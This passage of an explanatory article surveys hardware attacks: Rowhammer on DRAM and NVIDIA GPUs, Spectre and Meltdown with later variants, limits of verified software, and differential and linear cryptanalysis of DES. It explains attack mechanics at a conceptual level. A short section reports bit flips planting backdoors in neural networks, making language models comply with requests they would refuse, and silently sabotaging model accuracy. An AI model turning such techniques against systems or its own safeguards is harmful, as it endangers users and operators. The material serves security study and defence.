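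Seaborn and Dullien also tested 29 laptops and saw flips on 15. They warned that the sample was not representative and that a laptop without flips might still be vulnerable. One laptop had produced flips in under five minutes. After a firmware update it seemed fixed, but flips appeared again after almost 40 minutes of hammering. They suspected that the update had made the memory refresh more often.

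Google changed Native Client to forbid the instruction that clears data from the cache. This blocked the published exploit, but Seaborn and Dullien suspected there were other ways to access DRAM often enough to flip bits. In 2016 another group caused bit flips from JavaScript, so an attack that had once required physical possession of a device could now start from a web page.

### Refresh defences, error correction and DDR5

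Manufacturers of the next generation of memory, DDR4, built in a defence called target row refresh, which detects rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. However, the chip can track only a few rows at a time. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown et al., 2026) describes how an attack called TRRespass exploited this limit in 2020. It hammered many decoy rows along with the rows next to its target, so the chip lost track of the rows next to the target. This brought bit flips back on roughly 30% of modern DDR4 modules.

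TRRespass opened every row in a pattern equally often. In 2022 Blacksmith used an automated search to find patterns that opened the important rows more often than the decoys, and produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte. Memory was also becoming easier to disturb. Hu and colleagues give the lowest reported number of openings needed for a flip as about 139,000 in DDR3, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type of memory used in phones.

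Servers often have another protection, error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with each block of data. Each check covers a different selection of bits, so when one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it and the hardware can restore it. The usual version can also detect two flips in a block but can't locate them. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single flip elsewhere. The hardware then changes a correct bit and reports the error as fixed.

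ECC works well against random errors, which rarely affect three bits in the same small block. An attacker who can choose where to hammer and repeat the flips is much more likely to change three bits in one block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists successful attacks on ECC modules, published in 2019 for DDR3 and in 2025 for DDR4.

DDR5 chips correct some errors internally, but attacks published in 2024 and 2026 caused bit flips in DDR5 as well. The DDR5 standard also includes refresh management, which gives a busy chip extra time to protect its rows, but Hu and colleagues cite research showing that the memory controllers of DDR5 processors don't use it.

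### The same attack on graphics cards

Graphics processing units (GPUs), which also run most AI models, have their own type of DRAM. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to show Rowhammer on this memory in a separate graphics card. In *GPUHammer*, they attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They had to work out which addresses shared a bank, because NVIDIA does not publish this, and hammer from many threads at once, because graphics memory responds slowly.

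The card's memory also had a refresh defence. Patterns of up to 16 rows caused no bit flips, while those of 17 or more consistently did, which suggests the defence could track 16 rows per bank. But the attack caused only eight flips across four banks, and none on two other cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

These tests ran with ECC off, the default on many such cards because ECC uses about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. In July 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, as reported in TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. The GPUHammer researchers agreed that this would stop their attack with a reasonable loss of memory and speed. But the advice depended on flips being so rare that two or three would hardly ever fall in the same block.

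Three more attacks became public on 2 and 3 April 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). All three flipped a bit in the card's own page tables or page directory to take over its memory, and then reached the computer's main memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only if the IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, and it is off by default on many machines.

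The third attack, GPUBreach, worked even with the IOMMU enabled. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the compromised card to corrupt data that it was allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver trusted. The driver then wrote outside its proper memory area, giving the attacker administrator access. The IOMMU had enforced its rules correctly, but the driver had not checked the data it received. On an A6000, the takeover took less than 20 seconds, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

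| Attack | Cards | Bit flips reported | Protection in place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | 8 in four banks | ECC off | wrecked the accuracy of image classifiers |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | 25 cards tested | 129 per bank on average | ECC and IOMMU off | read and wrote all main memory |
| GeForge (April 2026) | RTX 3060, A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | ECC and IOMMU off | administrator access |
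| GPUBreach (April 2026) | A6000 | about 6 per bank | ECC off, IOMMU on | administrator access |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | about 4,500 to 23,600 per bank, with ECC off | ECC on, tested on the A6000 only | administrator access |

GPUThor, from the same Toronto group as GPUHammer, changed the assessment of ECC by producing far more bit flips. It found that the card merged many repeated requests for a row into one, which had weakened earlier attacks. Its attack avoided this by sending requests from separate groups of threads to different parts of the row. GPUThor also found that the refresh defence acted only about once every 72 refresh intervals, so the attack could concentrate on the rows next to the target for most of a pattern and finish with decoys. It opened the rows next to the target 6.6 times as often as the earlier attack did.

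With ECC off, the four cards produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, which approaches the rate of Blacksmith on DDR4. In the four banks tested on each card, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three, where a block is the group of bits that ECC would treat as a unit.

Only the A6000 could be tested with ECC on, because the cloud provider that owned the other cards did not allow it. On the A6000, the attack caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, about one for every hour of hammering. Each one crashed the card, which then had to be reset. ECC also miscorrected one triple bit flip without reporting a problem.

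Both kinds of error led to a takeover. The miscorrected flip let the attacker use the GPUBreach method even with the IOMMU on. A detected error shuts down the card, but programs on it kept running for about 10 milliseconds after the error. With the IOMMU off, this was long enough for the attacker to gain administrator access to the host computer, which survived the crash. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in positions suitable for this. Finding suitable flips without crashing the card took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

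The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on, but the experiments showed this only for the A6000. The researchers found no flips on the cards they tested with newer generations of GDDR6, or with GDDR6X or HBM memory. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear, because GPUHammer found only eight flips on a card where GPUThor later found more than 57,000.

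In its notice of 21 August 2026, NVIDIA recommended using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, warned its members that a driver update alone would not fully solve the problem. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction or a counter for every row, so that no row under attack goes untracked. Both would have to be built into future hardware.

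### What bit flips do to neural networks

A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers called weights. A single wrong bit among millions of weights usually makes no difference, but the effect depends on which bit flips.

GPUHammer's targets stored each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent, and ten give the digits. The exponent sets the number's size as a power of two. Changing its top bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and the error spreads through the rest of the calculation.

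The attacker in this experiment shared a card with someone who was running an image classifier. Just before the classifier loaded, the attacker freed a piece of memory with a known weak cell, so that some of the classifier's weights would land there. A single bit flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, about what random guessing would achieve with the test's 1,000 categories. Four other classifiers did equally badly.

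These were the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, each flipping a bit in a different weight. On average, an attacker needed only eight attempts to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. Flips in the bits that store a weight's digits had almost no effect. The attack also failed on models that used 32 bits per weight, because none of the few flips available on that card fell in the right position.

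Other researchers have used bit flips to plant backdoors, hidden behaviours that a chosen condition triggers. Lin and colleagues also cite work in which bit flips made language models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

GPUBreach can sabotage a model without changing its weights. With control of the card's memory, it changed one instruction in cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that performs the matrix calculations for many AI programs. The accuracy of several image classifiers fell from as much as 80% to zero, with almost no change in their response time. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would not reveal the sabotage.

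## How can a processor that computes correctly leak secrets?

Rowhammer corrupts data in memory, but Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks published in January 2018, cause no errors. The processor gives every program the right results, but the time it takes reveals data that the attacker has no permission to read. This kind of leak, through how a computation runs rather than through its output, is called a side channel.

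### Caches, predictions and discarded work

A processor may wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory. To avoid this delay, it keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory divided into lines, typically of 64 or 128 bytes. A program with a precise clock can therefore time a read to tell whether the data was already in the cache.

Processors also save time by working ahead. Programs are full of branches, where the next instruction depends on some condition. If the condition depends on a value that has not yet arrived, the processor guesses the outcome using its branch predictor, which keeps a record of recent branches. It saves the contents of its registers and continues along the guessed path, which is called speculative execution. If the guess is right, the processor keeps the results. Otherwise it discards them, restores the registers and takes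 the other path. Intel's Skylake processors can have up to 224 instructions in progress at once, according to *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019).

When the processor undoes a wrong guess, it restores only what programs can see directly, such as the registers. Data it fetched into the cache by mistake stays there. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Spectre Attacks* that engineers assumed wrong guesses had no consequences for security because the processor undoes them.

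A processor can meet its specification and still leak secrets because the specification defines what each instruction should do but not how long it should take. Hill and colleagues trace this definition of correctness to IBM's System/360 of 1964. Leaving out timing let manufacturers build faster processors that still ran old software. After the attacks became public, Intel (2018) said that being susceptible to them did not mean a processor was working outside its functional specification.

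### Timing attacks and warnings before 2018

Side channels were an old idea. In the 1970s, the TENEX operating system compared a typed password with the real one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker could place the guess across the boundary between two pages of memory and observe whether the system went on to read the second page. If it did, the characters before the boundary were right, so the attacker could work out the password one character at a time. An eight-letter password would take at most 208 guesses (8 × 26) instead of about 209 billion.

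The US Department of Defense covered side channels in its security criteria of 1983–85, but many processor designers thought these channels mattered little outside government. *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (Sibert, Porras and Lindell, 1995) warned that hardware protection received much less scrutiny than software, and that this was becoming harder to justify as processors grew more complex. It also noted that programs could secretly pass each other information through cache timing, but it did not describe Spectre or Meltdown.

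In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a computation takes could reveal secret keys. To compute an RSA signature *m*ᵈ, a simple program goes through the bits of the private number *d*, squaring its running result at each bit and also multiplying by *m* if the bit is 1. The multiplications take slightly different times for different messages. An attacker who has timed many signatures can guess one bit of *d*, predict which messages should take longer, and check this against the measurements before moving on to the next bit. Like the fault attacks of the following year, this attack does not break RSA's mathematics.

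Cache attacks revealed more detail. Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* describes an attack on a Pentium 4 with Hyper-Threading, a feature that lets two programs share one processor core and its caches. A spy program filled the cache with its own data and repeatedly timed its reads of that data. Slow reads showed which parts of the cache the other program had just used. While the widely used OpenSSL library calculated an RSA signature, squarings and multiplications left different patterns. The order of these operations revealed about 200 bits of each 512-bit secret exponent, and the patterns of individual multiplications revealed another 110 on average. Together, these bits were enough to factor the RSA key.

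Percival wanted processor designers to stop one program from pushing another's data out of a shared cache. He also recommended that operating systems keep programs with different privileges from sharing a core, and that cryptographic software read memory in the same order whatever the key. He estimated that the last measure could slow RSA by as little as 10%.

According to Netcraft's *Researcher attack could expose SSL certs on shared servers*, Intel acknowledged the flaw and worked on it with operating-system vendors. Torvalds said he would be surprised if anyone managed a real-world attack. Percival replied that "when Linus doesn't understand a problem, he won't fix it", as OutsideIn quotes him in *Hyper-Threading, Linus Torvalds vs. Colin Percival*. On the Linux kernel mailing list, one participant rated the severity at 1 on a scale of 0 to 100 unless someone demonstrated the attack in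 a more realistic setting, and Kleen (2005), in *Hyper-Threading Vulnerability*, agreed. The skeptics had some reason for doubt, since Percival had kept other activity on the machine to a minimum.

In June 2007, Theo de Raadt, the founder of OpenBSD, gave another warning, about the errata, or known faults, that Intel had listed for its Core 2 processors. LinuxReviews' *Theo de Raadt on the Intel Core 2 Jun 27, 2007* reproduces his message, which said that ordinary programs would certainly be able to exploit some of them. Intel replied that it had a well-known process for telling customers about errata, according to LinuxDevices' *Core 2 Duo alleged to have “non-fixable” bugs* (2007). Webster's *Linus Torvalds on Core 2 Duo Errata* (2007) reports that Torvalds called the faults "totally insignificant". De Raadt was right that processors deserved more attention from security researchers. But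 he was looking at cases where the chip departed from its specification, and checking all of them would not have revealed Spectre.

### How Spectre reads past a bounds check

Programs often check that a requested position lies inside a list before they read from it. Kocher and colleagues use an example like this:

```
if (x < length)
    y = table[list[x] * 256]
```

The second line reads an item from the list and uses it to choose an entry in a table. Each item is one byte, which has 256 possible values, and multiplying by 256 puts the entry for each value in a different cache line. Suppose that an attacker can choose *x*, and that a secret byte with the value 84 is stored somewhere beyond the end of the list. The attack has five steps:

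1. The attacker runs the code several times with valid positions, so the branch predictor learns to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker pushes the length and the table out of the cache. The processor will now have to wait for the length before it can finish the check.
3. The attacker supplies an *x* that points to the secret byte. The processor guesses that the check will pass and reads the byte.
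4. Still speculating, the processor reads the table entry for 84, which brings that entry into the cache. The length then arrives and the check fails. The processor discards both values, but the table entry remains in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 table entries. The entry for 84 is faster than the rest, so the secret byte is 84.

Repeating this with other positions reveals the rest of the program's memory. An unoptimised version read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet, and it still worked with up to 188 simple instructions between the check and the leak.

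Web browsers had relied on such checks to confine scripts. Kocher and colleagues wrote a JavaScript program that read private memory from the Chrome process it ran in. Chrome had made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, but the script made its own clock using a second thread that counted continuously.

A second form of Spectre, branch target injection, needs no bounds check. Some jumps go to an address that the program looks up as it runs, and the processor predicts the destination from recent jumps. On the Intel processors tested, the predictor did not distinguish between programs. An attacker could therefore make jumps in one program that caused a second program to jump speculatively to an address the attacker chose, where existing code would leak the second program's memory. Kocher and colleagues borrowed the idea of using fragments of existing code, and the word "gadget"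 for them, from return-oriented programming. Unlike Shacham's return-oriented attack, which needed a buffer overflow to start, branch target injection works on software with no flaws.

### How Meltdown differs

Spectre makes a victim program read its own memory, so the attacker has to find suitable code in that program. In Meltdown, the attacker's own code reads memory that belongs to the kernel, the central part of the operating system.

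Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's address space for speed. A permission bit marked that memory as off-limits to ordinary programs. But the vulnerable processors fetched the data first and raised an error only when the instruction was due to finish. In the meantime, later instructions could use the forbidden byte to select a table entry, as in Spectre. The processor then discarded the byte and reported the error, which the attacker's program could catch or suppress. The attacker recovered the byte by timing reads of the table entries.

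In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues read data at an average of 552 kilobytes per second on one Intel processor, with 0.009% of bytes wrong, when the data was in the nearest cache. They could read data outside the caches at about 3 kilobytes per second after some optimisation. On Linux, the kernel's address space included all of the computer's physical memory, so any program could use the attack to read every other program's data. The researchers showed how to recover an encrypted disk's key from VeraCrypt, a disk-encryption program that keeps the key in memory.

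Meltdown affected most Intel processors and some from Arm, IBM, Apple and Samsung. Lipp and colleagues could not reproduce it on AMD processors, although these also ran instructions after a forbidden read. Spectre worked on Intel, AMD and Arm designs because they all speculate past branches.

### Why several teams found the flaws at about the same time

According to the Wikipedia article *Transient execution CPU vulnerability*, nearly all Intel processors made since 1995 had the flaws. After more than twenty years, several groups found them within months of one another. Flashpoint reports that Jann Horn at Google's Project Zero, two researchers at Cyberus Technology and a team at Graz University of Technology each discovered Meltdown separately. Horn and another group also found Spectre independently. The Taipei Times (2018) reported that Horn had made both discoveries by April 2017.

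Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, attributes this to research they had all read. Cache timing attacks were well developed by 2005. In 2013, researchers showed that a processor did much of the work of a forbidden kernel read before blocking it, which revealed how the kernel's memory was laid out but not what it contained. A more precise cache timing method followed in 2014, and in 2016 other researchers found that branch prediction leaked information. Fogh compares the field to a map on which Meltdown was the "single blind spot" by the end of 2016.

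Even so, most of the people close to the problem did not expect to find anything. Fogh proposed the idea in March 2017 to colleagues in Graz, who were all sceptical and finished another project first. He tried it himself that summer, failed to read any kernel memory, and published the negative result in July.

The discoveries were also less independent than the list suggests. Michael Schwarz of the Graz team told reporters that his team became suspicious when developers pushed hard for certain changes to Linux without explaining why. They concluded that companies were secretly preparing for a serious attack, and this probably helped them find it.

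Schneier (2018), in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, says the attacks took so long to find because people with the right skills were busy with ordinary software flaws. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown attackers always have the advantage* (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s that warned about fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries, and says the attack took twenty years because it was hard to carry out. Fogh's account supports both explanations. The attacks became much easier to find once other researchers had published the parts, but someone still had to think that combining them was worth several months of work.

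### The fixes and what they cost

The main defence against Meltdown, page-table isolation, removes almost all of the kernel's memory from each program's address space, so the program has no valid address for reading it. Researchers designed this defence, originally called KAISER, before they knew about Meltdown, to hide the kernel's location in memory. It makes calls to the kernel slower because the processor has to switch address spaces each time. Intel's later processors fixed the fault in hardware.

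Bounds-check attacks are harder to remove, because the hardware cannot identify which checks protect a secret. Developers first put a barrier instruction after risky checks to make the processor wait for the result, but this slowed some programs considerably. Many then switched to a logical operation that keeps the position inside the list even during speculation. Either way, someone has to find the risky checks. A compiler could protect every branch automatically, but Kocher and colleagues warned that this would severely reduce performance.

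To counter branch target injection, Intel and AMD added controls that limit predictions or clear the predictor. Google engineers devised a software alternative called a retpoline, which replaces a jump with a return instruction. The processor normally uses a separate predictor for returns, and the retpoline makes that predictor predict the address of a harmless loop. The processor speculatively runs the loop until it determines the real destination. Skylake processors, however, fell back on the ordinary predictor when the return predictor ran out of entries, so operating systems had to keep the return predictor filled.

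Benchmarks on Intel's eighth-generation Core processors ran 2% to 14% slower with the Spectre patches, according to the Wikipedia article, and older computers slowed down more. Turning off speculation would stop these attacks, but Hill and colleagues doubted that anyone could then sell a fast processor. Kocher and colleagues called all the software fixes stop-gaps. They pointed out that protecting the cache alone is not enough, because speculation can also affect the timing of other parts of the processor.

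### Variants from 2018 to 2026

By October 2018, Hill and colleagues had listed a dozen variants and related attacks. In one, the processor read a value from memory before an earlier instruction had finished replacing it, and so worked with old data. Another, NetSpectre, leaked data over a network without running any of the attacker's code on the victim's computer. It leaked less than one bit per minute, so extracting a 128-bit key would take over two hours. Researchers have since classified these attacks systematically.

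Later attacks also defeated the fixes. In 2022, Branch History Injection got around hardware protections against branch target injection, and Retbleed exploited the return instructions that retpolines depend on. In 2025, FLOP attacked a different kind of guess, in which Apple's M3 processor sometimes predicts the value a memory read will return and continues with it before the real value arrives.

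SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (August 2026) reported that all the major Spectre variants worked on three commercial processors based on RISC-V, an open design standard. The researchers read kernel memory from one of them at 338 bytes per second. The software defences developed over years for Intel and Arm processors do not carry over directly, so manufacturers of newer designs face the same attacks without ready-made protection.

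Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT published another attack that month, on a defence called Safe RET. Linux uses Safe RET on AMD processors to clear harmful return predictions two instructions before the kernel executes a return. The attacker times a hardware interrupt to arrive between the clearing and the return, and the code that handles the interrupt alters the predictions again. The attacker makes this easier by pushing the Safe RET code out of the cache, which slows the two instructions.

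凤凰网's *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the test results. With the usual protections on, the attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, it found and read the file that holds Linux's password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords), taking 18 minutes on average. The attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. The full demonstration used AMD's Zen 2 design, but AMD's warning covered Zen 1 to Zen 4. Linux developers have added a patch. Bada's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (2026) reports that Intel, whose protections the work also affected, chose to pay a bounty rather than issue a fix.

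In September 2026, the research group VUSec announced Branch Target Reuse, an attack on just-in-time compilers. These compilers, found in browsers, language runtimes and the operating-system kernel, produce machine code while a program runs. According to *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026), the attack affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that it can obtain a Linux administrator's password hash in minutes.

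### Why proofs did not protect verified software

Formally verified software has a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. A well-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers completed a computer-checked proof of its main code in 2009 and later proved that it stops programs from passing information to one another except through permitted routes.

A proof that a program is secure needs a model of the machine. The usual model has registers and memory, and executes one instruction after another. If a bounds check fails in this model, the code after it never runs, so the proof can ignore what that code would do with a secret. A real processor may run that code speculatively. The theorem is still true of the model, but the model leaves out the behaviour that Spectre uses. Kocher and colleagues list proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof of its own safety,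 among the methods that relied on the false assumption that a processor would faithfully execute a program's checks. Cryptographic code written to resist cache attacks had a similar gap, because its developers had considered only the instructions that the program officially executes.

The seL4 developers could answer that their proof about information flow explicitly excluded timing channels. Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, had also studied those channels before Spectre became public. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) found that recent Intel processors offered no effective way to clear the branch predictor, and that emptying every cache did not close the cache channels on either Arm or x86. On this view, the fault lay in the agreement between hardware and software, because manufacturers did not specify what a processor's timing could reveal. Without that specification, software developers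 could not prove that the timing was safe.

This is a fair defence of the proofs, but a weaker defence of people's confidence in them. Users can learn from a list of exclusions where a proof stops, but not how much damage an attack outside its scope could do. Before 2018, the best-known timing attacks recovered cryptographic keys from programs whose timing depended on the key. Few readers would have taken "excludes timing channels" to mean that an attacker might read all of a computer's memory.

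Verification researchers have since begun to include speculation in their models, as in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026). Such a model covers only the kinds of guess it describes, so one that included predicted branches but not predicted memory values would miss FLOP. Manufacturers also do not document everything their processors guess. Hill and colleagues therefore called for redefining a correct processor as one that computes the right results and prevents leaks through timing.

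## What happens when an attack class is known in secret first?

Outside researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown and then told the processor manufacturers. In contrast, the designers of the US Data Encryption Standard understood differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking ciphers, by 1974. They built in protection against it but kept it secret, and it did not appear in public research until 1990.

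### How comparing two messages cancels the key

A block cipher uses a secret key to encrypt a message in pieces of fixed length. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits each block into halves and runs 16 rounds. Each round puts one half through a scrambling function that also uses some of the key, XORs the result with the other half, and swaps the halves. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

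The scrambling function XORs its half of the block with key bits and passes the result to eight S-boxes, fixed lookup tables that each replace six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that is not linear, meaning that everywhere else each output bit is the XOR of certain input bits. If the S-boxes were linear too, anyone could find the key with simple algebra.

Don Coppersmith, who helped design the DES S-boxes at IBM, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that an attacker who tries to trace one message through the rounds soon loses track of it, because unknown key bits enter every S-box.

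Tracing the difference between two messages avoids this problem. Suppose six bits of one message are 000001 and the corresponding bits of another are 110101. Their difference, or XOR, is 110100. The cipher XORs both with the same key bits, say 010010, and gets 010011 and 100111. The difference between these is still 110100 because the key bits cancel out, whatever their value.

An S-box changes differences unevenly. In the first S-box of DES, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100. If all 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would occur for two of these pairs. Instead, eight never occur, and 0010 occurs for eight pairs. An attacker who knows the input difference can therefore predict the output difference with probability 1/4, then work out the difference entering the next round, and repeat this for later rounds.

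Biham and Shamir (1991), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, used such predictions to recover the key:

1. The attacker chooses many pairs of messages with the same difference and gets someone who holds the key to encrypt them.
2. For each pair, the attacker assumes that the differences followed the predicted pattern until the last round. This gives the difference that should have come out of each S-box in that round. The encrypted messages show what went into the round before the key was added.
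3. Only some key bits are consistent with both. In the example above, suppose that the output difference is 0100. Only one pair of inputs with the right difference produces it, 010011 and 100111, so the key bits must be 010010 or 100110. The other 62 possibilities are ruled out.
4. Most pairs did not follow the pattern, and they suggest more or less random key bits. The pairs that did follow it all suggest the right ones, which therefore come up most often if there are enough pairs.

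### How IBM protected DES

DES began in the early 1970s, when a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's designers called differential cryptanalysis the "T attack" and chose the cipher's S-boxes largely to resist it.

One of their rules was that, for any input difference other than zero, no more than eight of the 32 pairs may give the same output difference. The example above is thus the worst case that the rule allows. Coppersmith calls an S-box active if its two inputs differ. An attacker can predict the output difference of each active S-box with probability at most 1/4, so a pattern that involves *n* of them has a probability of at most

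(1/4)ⁿ

This treats the S-boxes as statistically independent, which is not quite true, but Coppersmith says that the error makes no material difference.

Other rules made *n* large. For example, if two inputs to an S-box differ in a single bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, and the wiring between rounds sends those bits to different S-boxes. As a result, most patterns average at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round.

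The attacker's best option is a pattern with three active S-boxes in every second round and none in between. The designers added a rule for this case. The bound for three S-boxes is 1/64, but the best such pattern in DES has a probability of only 35/8192, or about 1 in 234, for every two rounds. An attacker can avoid predicting some of the first and last rounds, so the pattern only has to hold for about 12 rounds. It does so with probability (1/234)⁶, or roughly once in 160 trillion pairs.

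That is close to what Biham and Shamir's eventual attack on the full cipher required, which was 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or about 141 trillion. Trying every key takes more encryptions, up to 2⁵⁶, but attackers can do those on their own computers. The chosen messages amount to over a thousand terabytes and must go through a machine that holds the secret key. Coppersmith considered the attack infeasible for this reason.

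### Suspicion, then publication

The government published the whole DES algorithm but not the reasons for its design. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had advised IBM. According to Coppersmith, discussions with the agency led to the decision to withhold the reasons, because they would have revealed differential cryptanalysis. The method worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

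When people asked the NSA to justify the S-boxes, it answered that parts of the design were "sensitive", according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996). Many cryptographers feared that the agency had altered the tables to hide a trapdoor, a weakness that would let it read encrypted messages easily. They examined the S-boxes and found oddities. Schneier mentions that Shamir noticed an imbalance in the entries but did not turn it into an attack. Without an official explanation, outsiders could not tell whether an odd feature was a trapdoor, a defence or an accident.

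Biham and Shamir presented differential cryptanalysis in 1990. Their first version could break DES with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key, but not the full 16-round cipher. An attack on all 16 rounds followed two years later. Shortly before they published a book on the subject, Coppersmith told them that IBM had known about the method all along.

Coppersmith had an obvious interest in defending DES, but Biham and Shamir had already produced good evidence for this account. In 1990 they pointed out that their attack showed how crucial the unpublished design rules were. They then tested changes to the cipher in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993). Reordering the same eight S-boxes could reduce the number of chosen messages the attack needed from 2⁴⁷ to about 2³⁸. Random S-boxes made DES very easy to break, and changing even one entry in one table could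 weaken it, so the original design's resistance is hard to explain as luck.

Ciphers whose designers did not know about the attack did much worse. FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT, had a structure similar to that of DES but was meant to run fast on small processors. Its designers described it as better than DES in several respects. After Bert den Boer broke the original four-round version in 1988, they moved to eight rounds, which Biham and Shamir broke with about 128 chosen messages. The designers then allowed any even number of rounds, but the attack still beat trying every key for all versions with up to 31. Biham and Shamir's figures show how much difference the design of a round made:

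| Rounds | Chosen messages needed for DES | Chosen messages needed for FEAL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 16,384 | 128 |
| 12 | 2.1 billion | 2.1 million |
| 16 | 141 trillion | 537 million |

### Linear cryptanalysis and the rule that IBM missed

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric presented a different attack on DES. In *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher*, Matsui (1994) looked for simple equations that hold for an S-box either more than half the time or less than half the time. In the fifth S-box, for example, one of the input bits equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, so an attacker who assumes they differ will be right 81% of the time.

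An attacker can chain such equations, much like differences. In a version of DES with three rounds, using this equation in the first and last rounds gives a relation between message bits, encrypted bits and two key bits. This relation holds 70% of the time. The attacker works out the message side of the relation for many messages and takes a majority vote, which reveals the XOR of the two key bits. The relation gets weaker with more rounds, and for the full cipher its probability differs from one half by less than one in three million. Matsui calculated that 2⁴⁷ messages would still be enough.

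This is the same number as for the differential attack, but the attacker needs only to know the messages, not choose them. Against eight rounds, Matsui could work from encrypted English text alone, because ordinary text is far from random. In 1994 he reduced the requirement for full DES to 2⁴³ messages and carried out the attack on twelve computers. It took fifty days, forty of which were spent producing the messages and their encryptions. Bogdanov and Vejre (2017), in *Linear Cryptanalysis of DES with Asymmetries*, say that Matsui's method was still the best attack of its kind on DES.

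Another of the IBM designers' rules was that no single output bit of an S-box should be close to a linear function of the inputs. But the most lopsided equation in DES, which Matsui used for the fifth S-box, combines four output bits. Coppersmith writes that a stronger rule covering such combinations would have been more useful, but that "to the best of my recollection" the team did not have one. He believes the weaker rule still helped. The team made differential attacks about as hard as it could, but left an opening for a related attack that it apparently had not worked out.

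Neither method ended the use of DES. Critics had spent years looking for a hidden weakness, but the decisive one was the short key, which was in the published specification. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had argued in the 1970s that the key was too short, estimating that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

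### Ciphers with a proof against differential attacks

Once differential cryptanalysis was public, designers could try to prove that a cipher resisted it. Nyberg and Knudsen, in *Provable Security Against a Differential Attack*, showed that this was possible for ciphers built like DES, assuming that each round has an independent key. With a suitable scrambling function and a block of *n* bits, any difference between two inputs produces a particular difference between their outputs with probability at most 2³⁻ⁿ. For 64-bit blocks, this limit is 2⁻⁶¹, so an ordinary differential attack would need nearly every possible message.

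Their example cipher had six rounds, and its scrambling function cubed 33-bit numbers in a special form of arithmetic. Cubing spreads differences almost perfectly, but it is algebraically simple, since each output bit depends on products of at most two input bits. In 1997, Knudsen and Thomas Jakobsen used this simplicity to break the cipher with 512 chosen messages and about 2⁴¹ steps of computation.

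Their attack takes differences of differences. With ordinary numbers, for example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, those numbers differ by 2 each time, and the next differences are zero. Any simple enough formula reduces to zero in this way after a few steps, whatever constants it contains. The attacker therefore compares large groups of messages, which the theorem did not cover, instead of pairs. With large enough groups, the formula for most of the cipher gives a fixed value that does not depend on the key. A guess at the last round's key is wrong if it does not lead back to that value.

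COCONUT98 also had a proof, based on theory developed in *Provable Security for Block Ciphers by Decorrelation* (Vaudenay, 1998). The cipher has four ordinary rounds, then a step called a decorrelation module, then four more rounds. The module uses its own part of the key and is meant to make differences unpredictable. Averaged over all keys, it turns a given difference into any particular other one with probability about 2⁻⁶⁴.

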